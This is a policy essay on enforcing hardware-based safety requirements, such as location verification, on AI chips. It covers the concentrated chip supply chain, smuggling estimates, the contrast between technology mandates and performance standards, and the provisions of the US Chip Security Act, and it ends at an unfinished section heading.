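# Enforcing hardware-based safety requirements on a concentrated chip industry

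## How AI chips are made and what a built-in safety requirement is

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best known include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. AI companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, and since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced ones to China. An export restriction does not by itself let a government track where a chip goes after its first sale. Some legislators and researchers therefore propose requiring every advanced AI chip to have, or be subject to, a mechanism that guards against smuggling or misuse. A rule that a product must contain a particular device or feature is called a technology mandate, and the chips it applies to are called covered chips. How well such a mandate could work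 depends a good deal on who makes the chips, and at which point in the process.

### From design to data centre

The Nvidia H100 came out in 2022 at about $34,000 and was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the H100's manufacture into design, fabrication and packaging. Assemblers then mount the packaged chip on a circuit board, the board in a server and the server in a data-centre rack.

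Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. By late 2025 the top five designers had shipped roughly 20 million, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of those units and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, followed by Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. These shares are estimates because the companies do not consistently disclose sales, and most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have ranges that span a factor of about two. The estimates also go out of date quickly. For example, the computing power shipped by Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google with its TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Broadcom's role in Google's TPUs also shows that a chip's designer is not always a single firm.

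Nvidia sends its finished design to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whichever company designed them. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls cut it off from TSMC. Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of units in 2025. Market-share tables tend to understate TSMC's share of AI chip production because they cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and televisions. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) still puts TSMC at 72.5% of that broader market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. TSMC depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that pattern the finest features.

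High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of the chip, is made mainly by three other companies. It feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung only 15%, so the ranking changed even though the number of main makers did not. The memory goes to TSMC, which packages it with the processor by setting the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

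Packaging is the production step that most clearly separates AI chips from other chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take 80–85% of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging. The same four companies took only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and much of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Someone counting AI chips as they are made would probably learn more at the packaging line than at the wafer line.

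Server assembly is less concentrated. The largest assembler is Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that also assembles most iPhones. Its chairman said in October 2026 that its share of AI servers had reached 40% and that it was aiming for 45% as early as 2027 (Observer, *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers*, 2026). Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, also sell Nvidia-based machines.

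Some servers then go to the large cloud companies, and others pass through distributors and resellers in several countries, including shell companies that vanish after a shipment. Ownership is more concentrated than distribution. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

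Concentration, the share of output that comes from a few firms, therefore varies widely by stage. It is close to total in fabrication and packaging, high in memory and design, moderate in assembly and low in distribution. This complicates enforcement, because a legislature can get a feature into nearly every chip by regulating a few designers, but most known smuggling begins further down the chain, where concentration is lower.

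### Firmware, keys and attestation

A designer can add a safety feature to a chip through circuitry or through firmware. Circuitry has to be in the design before fabrication, so nobody can add it to chips already in use. Firmware is the low-level software that comes with a device and runs its hardware, and the designer can change it with an update. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* put the time needed for major changes to chip architecture at two to three years. It also cited research by IAPS staff suggesting that rolling out a firmware update for checking location might cost less than a million dollars.

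Most of the proposals also depend on pairs of cryptographic keys, which are long numbers. The holder of the secret key uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Nvidia already fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from an engineering department at the University of Chester. When the chip starts up, a built-in check verifies the firmware's signature. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. A remote computer can use this attestation to distinguish a genuine H100 running approved firmware from a machine imitating one.

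Nvidia built these functions for cloud customers who share hardware and do not trust one another. They offer much less protection against an owner with physical access to the chip. According to a report from the research organisation RAND, cited by Ansari, they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. An attestation of a chip's identity also does not reveal what its owner is computing. Confidential-computing techniques might one day let a developer prove facts about a training run without exposing the model, but on the H100 they did not extend to jobs spread across several chips, and frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.

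### The proposed features and their maturity

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have working prototypes or products. Those rated "near-term" still need engineering work but no basic research, those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and those rated "speculative" are concepts without a clear path to a product. The ratings are based on published literature, not tests, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so unpublished work inside the chip companies could be further along. The top level contains cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls and a few similar tools, none of which is a feature inside the chip.

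Location reporting is the closest to being ready. The chip sends a signed reply to a server at a known place, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and a tamper-resistant hardware version as requiring R&D. Researchers have demonstrated the software version on H100s, according to Transformer.

An operating licence would make a chip's performance depend on a signed permission that someone has to renew. In one scheme, the chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when the permission lapses. Intel has already sold processors with extra functions that customers pay to unlock, but a licence that could withstand a determined owner still requires R&D. The most detailed design, by the compute-security researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable a piece of essential circuitry. At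 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave room for defences against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage. Many countries would also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off, and this objection may be harder to overcome than the technical one.

Metering would count the arithmetic operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could check the size of a training run. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner and places trustworthy metering in the R&D tier.

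The least developed feature is a limit on connecting chips. It would allow fast links only within a fixed group of chips and slow all traffic outside it, so that nobody could combine chips from many small purchases into one large training cluster. No chip today has such a limit, and Ansari rates it speculative. It may also be becoming less useful, because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has yet shown that training this way can keep pace with the largest systems.

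Finally, a sealed enclosure would protect whatever else is inside. In the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) design, an extra processor sits with the AI chip in a protected case and monitors everything that goes in or out. If someone breaks the case open, the device erases its secret keys and can blow internal fuses that permanently disable the chip. Ansari gives enclosures no rating of their own but places FlexHEG in the R&D tier, and its inventors expect that high physical security could take several years. Ansari also argues for a lower standard than tamper-proofing, called tamper evidence, under which an attack may succeed as long as it leaves traces that an inspector can find later. That seems more realistic against a state with its own semiconductor laboratory, which could open a few chips but could hardly open thousands.

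Time is a constraint on every measure except the firmware ones. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### Smuggling, domestic rules and treaties

The most immediate reason for wanting such features is diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user the exporter was not authorised to supply. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers have assembled considerable evidence of diversion since Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Erich Grunewald of IAPS told the publication Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips lawfully into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them on to China.

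Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the fullest recent estimate of chip smuggling into China, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. The median would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI's figure blends two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first estimate starts from the export-side cases publicly alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted that total for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each might sell in a year and added an allowance for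 buyers who use no vendor, which gave about 700,000.

The two results overlap, which gives them some support, but both rest on uncertain inputs. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, and based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, seems to hold tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

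Other methods also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes this gap as consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace three likely pathways, including direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutes. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave an earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. The exact number is very uncertain, but a figure near zero would be hard to defend. None of these estimates covers computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. US rules generally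 permit such rentals, and a location check would not flag them.

Location reporting is the feature closest to use and the most directly relevant to smuggling. It is central to the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025. Other proposals aim to enforce rules on AI development itself. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train, but regulators have no independent technical way to check the totals developers report. A treaty between rival states would need such a check even more, because neither side would trust the other's reports. Ansari finds that the features most useful for a treaty, such as metering and hardware off-switches, are among the least mature, so the case for a mandate is currently much stronger for preventing smuggling than for verifying a treaty.

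A mandate for either purpose raises three questions that regulators of tankers, cars, engines and aircraft have also had to answer. How can anyone verify that each chip has the required feature and that the feature works? When is it enough to inspect the equipment, and when must someone monitor how its owners use it? If only a few companies make the chips, is the rule easier to enforce because there are few companies to check, or harder because the government cannot easily do without them?

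## Technology mandates and performance standards

The wording of a rule determines what an inspector has to check. A technology mandate could require a named part in every AI chip, a performance standard could set a result that the chip or its owner must achieve, and a management-based rule could order chip sellers to manage the risk themselves. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes these approaches by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. Technology mandates apply to the firm's actions, performance standards to its outputs, and management-based rules to its planning.

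### What each kind of rule asks a regulator to observe

Under a technology mandate, also called a design standard, the regulator chooses a device or method to produce the desired result and requires firms to use it. To check compliance, an inspector has to see the equipment, and can usually do so before it is used, at the firm that makes or installs it. A common example is a rule that power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas. An inspector who finds a scrubber still doesn't know how much sulphur dioxide leaves the chimney.

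A performance standard sets a required result and lets firms choose how to achieve it. The regulator has to observe the result at the firm that causes it, either as it happens or afterwards. The United States has used both technology mandates and performance standards to regulate sulphur dioxide. Besides the scrubber requirement, *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* cites a limit for new generators of 520 nanograms per joule of fuel. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) divide a performance standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test of whether the firm meets them. The requirement and the criterion are hard to enforce without a workable test.

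Some performance standards are much easier to test than others. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a Harvard workshop of academics and officials from a dozen US agencies. Participants noted that anyone can read the result from a continuous monitor on a smokestack, whereas a regulator assessing a nuclear plant has to rely on a computer simulation of accidents that have never happened. They also noted that tightly worded standards are easier to check than loose ones. An inspector needs judgement to decide whether a railway has kept trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, but can simply measure whether it is at least three feet from the track.

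A management-based rule requires a firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and usually to follow the plan. The regulator reads the plan and the firm's records, and returns periodically to check that the firm's practice matches them. US meat processors, for example, must identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, and state how often they will check it and what they will do when a reading exceeds the limit. Government inspectors may read all of a processor's plans and records and take their own samples, but the processor doesn't need their approval in advance. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out. In one survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging,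 although the figure is self-reported and includes facilities that carried out only some of their projects.

In practice, mandates and performance standards are hard to separate. A US court observed in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper than lights, and only a rule about seeing in the dark would allow drivers to use it instead. How much the two kinds of rule differ therefore depends largely on how many techniques could meet the standard at the time.

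### Four sample chip rules

Coglianese and Lazer treat a product rule as a technology standard if it requires particular design features and as a performance standard if it requires the product to pass a test. The table applies their distinction to four rules that a legislature might write for AI chips.

| Sample rule | Kind | What the regulator must observe | When | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
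| The chip must contain a tamper-evident module | Technology mandate | The module | Before sale, on samples | Designer or fabricator |
| The chip must report its location to within a stated distance | Performance standard for a device | The gap between reported and true location | In tests before sale, and in use if the duty continues | Designer, then also the owner |
| The chip must not be in a listed country | Performance standard for conduct | Where every covered chip is | Throughout the chip's life | Whoever holds the chip |
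| The seller must run a diversion-control programme | Management-based rule | The programme and the records of its use | At the start, then at intervals | Seller |

The tamper-evident module is the clearest mandate of the four, but it is also partly a performance standard, because "tamper-evident" describes a result: an attack leaves traces. A regulator could publish a list of approved modules, and an inspector would only have to match the part to the list. Alternatively, it could give a laboratory a fixed time to open the module and then see whether an independent inspector notices. The second version still requires a module but leaves its construction to the designer. According to Coglianese and colleagues, US rules for passenger trains similarly combine the two approaches by requiring a type of carriage design that absorbs crash energy and setting the amount it must absorb in tests.

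The location-reporting rule is a performance standard because it names a result and leaves the technique open. It could easily be mistaken for a mandate, since a designer would probably comply by adding something to the chip or its firmware. But the designer could time the chip's signed replies to a server, use a satellite receiver, or find another method. The rule also has all the parts of a performance standard. The requirement is a location report, the criterion is the stated distance, and the test is to put the chip in a known place and compare the reported location with the actual one.

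That test measures the accuracy of a report, and the rule does not directly restrict what the user does. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen would pass if it correctly reported that it was in Shenzhen. So would a chip in a licensed Malaysian data centre whose owner rents it to a Chinese company, or one used to train a prohibited model. A separate rule has to forbid certain places or uses, or require someone to act on the reports.

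Coglianese and colleagues describe this in terms of the distance between a standard's target and its ultimate aim. Their example is a rule requiring aircraft to have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. This is a performance standard, but its target is far from the aim of preventing injuries in crashes. A narrow target also leaves less freedom. A standard for a single pump in a factory may give the firm hardly any choice of how to comply. A location tolerance of a few metres might similarly restrict a chip designer, while one of several hundred kilometres would leave more options.

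The sample rule is also unclear about how long it applies to each chip. If a designer only has to sell chips that can report, testing a sample of them would be enough. If chips must keep reporting while in use, the regulator also needs data from the field, and a designer could breach the rule through no fault of its own if an owner disconnects a chip.

The listed-country rule comes much closer to the aim of stopping smuggling. It is also precise, since a chip is either in a listed country or not. But compliance is hard to observe because people who divert chips have a strong incentive to hide them. The high end of Epoch AI's range for the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times the low end, so a regulator relying on such estimates would not know how many chips were in breach, or which ones. Location reports could provide a way to check compliance, which is probably the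 best reason to require them.

A chip seller could structure its diversion-control programme like the meat rules. It would identify the points where chips might be diverted, such as a first order from an unfamiliar distributor, decide what to check at each point, and record the results. But the seller has limited reason to do this well, because doing so means turning away paying customers.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the amount of enforcement such a seller would need depends on its payoffs. A firm will plan voluntarily if the expected payoff from planning, E(M), exceeds the cost of planning, C<sub>p</sub>. It will then carry out the plan voluntarily if the actual payoff, M, is positive. If E(M) − C<sub>p</sub> and M are both negative, the regulator has to make the firm both plan and carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common case. Chip sellers probably fall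 into it.

Requiring firms to adopt the measures they identify, without also requiring them to plan, can make matters worse. In their example, a firm has a 10% chance of discovering a measure that saves it $1 million, so planning has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that it discovers a measure the government will force it to adopt at a cost of $2 million, planning has an expected loss of $100,000, and the firm does better not to plan. A chip seller that must drop every suspicious customer it identifies has a similar reason not to ask many questions.

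### The economic case against mandates

US policy has favoured performance standards for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993 and his successors kept, directs agencies to specify objectives instead of methods where feasible. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis calls performance standards "generally superior to engineering or design standards".

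The main argument against mandates is that firms know more than the government about their own costs and methods. A firm that can choose how to comply will look for the cheapest way. A mandate imposes one technique on everyone, so where firms differ it will require too much of some and too little of others. A tamper-evident module might be a modest addition for a designer whose chips already have protected keys, but a major redesign for one whose chips do not. A company that keeps all its chips in its own data centres might prevent diversion more cheaply with guards and regular stock-taking. A uniform performance standard has some of the same weakness, as Coglianese and Lazer note, because it holds firms with different costs to the same level, but it lets each firm choose how to comply.

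A mandate also gives firms little reason to improve on the required technique. A designer that invents a better safeguard has to persuade the regulator to change the rule before the invention counts towards compliance, and gets no credit for exceeding the requirement. Legislators can reduce this problem with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it proves that method works equally well. Montgomery and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because the firm has to pay to find the alternative and can't be sure of approval. They also warn that a mandate creates a guaranteed market for whoever sells the required technology, which gives companies a reason to lobby for their own to be chosen.

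These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence on how much the difference matters in practice. Coglianese and colleagues looked for systematic empirical studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule. They asked the workshop's participants, searched the academic literature, and queried an international mailing list on regulation, but found no such studies. About 15 years later, Montgomery and colleagues argued for performance standards but still described the main advantages as theoretical.

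### The replies

The best-supported argument for mandates is that they can be much cheaper to check. Fullerton (2001) points out that authorities who cannot measure emissions can still make sure that every power plant has a scrubber and every car a catalytic converter. On water pollution, the USDA Economic Research Service notes that emissions are the natural basis for regulating a factory's discharge pipe, but that the choice of standard is less clear for farm runoff, which may be impossible to observe. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, analysed a regulator that can observe each firm's pollution-control technology but neither its emissions nor its output. He found cases in which uniform standards lead to lower emissions and higher welfare than tradable pollution permits, which economists would usually prefer. How far inspection can replace measurement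 depends on how well the presence of a device predicts the result.

Penalties are another reason to intervene early. *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) models a firm that can spend money, a, to reduce the probability of a polluting accident, π(a). The accident would cost society D but the firm only d. Society wants to minimise π(a)D + a, while the firm minimises π(a)(d + w) + a, where w is the penalty it expects to pay after an accident. If the regulator sets w equal to D − d, the firm faces the full cost of an accident and spends the right amount on prevention. A performance standard is then enough, as long as the regulator can measure pollution cheaply.

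But the firm can't pay more than it owns. If an accident would do $100 million of damage and the firm has $40 million, it will take precautions as if the damage were $40 million. Hueth and Melkonyan show that it can then be better to specify the technology beforehand, monitor the firm's precautions as it operates, or do both. This seems very relevant to chip smuggling, where a shell company may have few assets and plan to dissolve before it can be penalized. A feature the designer has already built into the chip doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay.

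In their model, a design standard can be efficient only when the firm benefits privately from choosing a less effective technology. Chip designers plausibly do benefit in this way, since customers may dislike the more intrusive safeguards.

Defenders also say mandates give firms certainty. Some companies, especially small ones, would rather know exactly what to install than pay to work out how to reach a target. A chip designer that guesses wrong could spend years on redesign. Inspectors who are used to checklists can also find it hard to judge results. But a precise performance standard provides much of the same certainty. A designer can test a location report against a stated distance before production, while a duty to take "reasonable" precautions would leave it guessing. The certainty argument is therefore stronger against vague rules than against performance standards in general.

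The claim that mandates force firms to develop new techniques has less support. In *Permits, Standards, and Technology Innovation*, Montero (2002) found that standards can encourage more research than tradable permits in markets with few competitors, because a firm in such a market considers the effect on its rivals as well as its own costs. The AI chip market also has few competitors. However, Montero studied emission and performance standards, not technology mandates, and Requate's (2005) survey concludes that the ranking of policy instruments is ambiguous when markets are imperfect. The US car emission limits of 1970, which were meant to force new technology, also required results rather than a particular device. The evidence therefore supports strict performance standards more than technology mandates, which can hardly require a part that nobody has yet designed.

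### When each side is right

Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on two conditions. A performance standard is workable if the government can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at low cost. The measure can be quite indirect, as when a regulator calculates a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. A mandate is workable if firms have similar operations and their technology is stable over time. If both conditions hold, the performance standard will generally cost less because firms can choose their methods. If neither holds, a management-based rule has the strongest theoretical case.

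Chip designers only partly meet the condition for a mandate. They are few and their products have a lot in common, but the designs change quickly. A rule that required a function, such as a signed identity or a protected start-up check, would probably last longer than one that required a particular circuit, which could be out of date before most chips in use contained it. Designers and regulators can both measure the accuracy of location reporting on a test bench, so there seems to be little reason to prescribe the technique.

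Distributors and resellers are more varied, and outsiders can rarely see where their chips end up. In theory, management-based rules suit such firms. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think these strategies can produce positive results, but not ones significant or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The regulator must also be able to judge a firm's plan and punish a bad one. A 2002 government audit found that US meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plants' plans, even though they were present in every plant under their department's jurisdiction. A diversion-control programme therefore seems more suitable for an established server maker with records to inspect and a business to lose than for a reseller that may disappear.

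*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) advises regulators to examine closely how they would enforce each alternative, because performance-based rules can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. The Harvard workshop suggested that design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. The risk from large-scale chip diversion may well be high enough, but most of the proposed chip features are not yet known to work well. At present, a mandate is easiest to defend for functions that chips such as the H100 already have, including signed firmware and attestation, and much harder to defend for trustworthy metering or remote off-switches.

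## Who must comply under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to making a hardware-based safety requirement law. As first introduced, it would have required a location check in every advanced AI chip sent abroad. Later versions require a result rather than a specific mechanism and allow site audits as one way to achieve it, so a chip could comply without containing anything new.

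It is also unclear who would have to comply. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, describes the duty as falling on chip manufacturers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate, describes it as falling on exporters. The latest full text of the bill attaches the duty to the chip and leaves the Commerce Department to decide, after public comment, which "categories of persons" it covers.

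### The state of the bill in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Congress on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Supermicro over alleged diversion to China, which made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

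The latest full text of the Chip Security Act is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

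On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval its supporters needed, according to people who spoke to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and negotiators had not released its text. Eastland's sources said the chip measures had undergone "minimal changes". She described the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June amendment better than the original bill. The June amendment is therefore the best guide to what may become law, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording in November.

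The table compares the original bill and the June amendment with an intermediate draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). Huizenga prepared that draft for the previous year's defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement for a covered chip | A built-in or attached mechanism that carries out location verification | A mechanism that permits location verification | A mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
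| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Site audits count | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of problems | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Optional for Commerce to include in its rule |
| Who must supply data for a chip register | Licence holders | Licence holders | Anyone from designer to distributor |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory if Commerce identifies them | Optional for Commerce |
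| Waiver | None | Seven days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

The March 2026 committee version dates from between the versions in the last two columns and seems close in substance to the June amendment. The Congressional Budget Office lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as mechanisms that Commerce might require under the committee version. The office also found that firms that produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips would have to supply information on request, even if they have no export licence.

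### What the June 2026 amendment requires

The June 2026 amendment covers AI chips and computers in certain export-control categories if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The duty applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country.

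The Commerce Department would start an assessment on the day the Act became law. The department would identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a set that is technically feasible and cost-effective. Its report to Congress would be due within 210 days, proposed regulations within 270 days and a final rule within a year. That leaves 60 days between the report and the proposed rule, and about three months for public comments and revisions. The schedule looks tight for a rule that also has to define who must comply and how it applies in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws.

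The final rule may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so Commerce could not base it on a tamper-proof enclosure that might be ready in three years. The rule must also be consistent with the recommendations in the department's report, so an unambitious report would limit what the rule requires.

Four kinds of mechanism would qualify:

- Someone can audit or take stock of the chips periodically at the buyer's approved site.
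- A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable can periodically declare that all its chips are accounted for. A US company has to show that it keeps secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
- The chip can answer signals from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware, so that the server can check its location.
- Commerce can accept another method, or a combination, that shows "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern.

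The amendment calls the company declaration an "attestation", meaning a legal statement by a firm, not a chip's cryptographic signature. Commerce may vary the mechanism by region and by party. For example, it could accept declarations from Microsoft's data centres in Norway but require software checks for a new reseller in Malaysia.

The final rule may also require a firm to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in a lawful location. The same duty could cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable the mechanism or fake its results. The firm would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

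The May 2025 bill required licence holders to report when they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. A firm that never looked would seldom obtain such information. Under the June wording, a chip's failure to respond could itself require a report. That removes the incentive not to look, but it would also produce false alarms. If 1% of the chips in a 20,000-chip data centre missed a monthly check because of ordinary network faults, the firm would have 200 cases a month to resolve. Commerce could also decide not to include this duty at all.

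Commerce could keep a register of every covered chip's location and current user, and could demand information for it from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. The register would matter even if location checks were perfect, because some advanced chips may enter China lawfully. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the model it had permission to sell there. If such sales resumed, BIS would need a record of which chips were allowed in China to tell whether a chip located in Shanghai had been smuggled.

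A breach of the Act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A person who wilfully violates that law faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. These penalties are much more severe for a company like Nvidia than for a shell company that has already closed. The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee version to lead to penalties for very few additional people and to require only ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

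Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening, and would then repeat the assessment annually for three years. Each assessment must estimate the cost of defeating a mechanism at scale, which is probably the most useful number a regulator could have about it. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of the assessment, so a requirement arising from the first assessment might not come until four years after enactment.

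Commerce could waive any of these requirements in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. It would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt with the volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days beforehand.

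### What the limits do and do not exclude

Under the June amendment, the Act does not "direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it working outside a permitted area. Nor must he require a location mechanism that involves physical changes to the hardware. He need not apply the mechanism requirements to a fabricator unless it also designs the chips, or any of the rules to chips in the United States.

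These clauses are weaker than prohibitions, because not directing the Secretary to require a kill switch is different from forbidding him to require one. The Secretary "may" add stronger mechanisms later, and a future Secretary could argue that these clauses leave that power intact. The amendment also preserves his other enforcement powers under export law. A court might still read the list as evidence that Congress did not want such features, but a company would need different wording for a firm guarantee.

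The clause on hardware has become narrower. The August 2025 draft referred to any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which could have included a software check that relies on secret keys already stored in the chip. The June wording covers only mechanisms that need physical changes. The main technique under discussion, a firmware update that uses the keys in an H100, therefore falls outside the limit, and Commerce could require it. But if smugglers learned to defeat the software version, the Act would not direct Commerce to require the tamper-resistant circuitry that might stop them.

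The exclusion for fabricators mostly applies to TSMC. A company that both designs and makes its own chips would still have to comply. Even so, BIS could demand information for the register from anyone involved in manufacture, including TSMC. For example, BIS could ask TSMC how many chips it made for each designer and compare the total with the designer's records.

The domestic exclusion leaves a larger gap, because a chip needs a mechanism only when it leaves the United States or is transferred abroad. If a smuggler buys chips in California and ships them out under a false description, no exporter will have arranged an audit at the destination. A designer that put the same location firmware on all its chips would close much of this gap, but the Act does not direct Commerce to require this.

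### How far this is a hardware mandate

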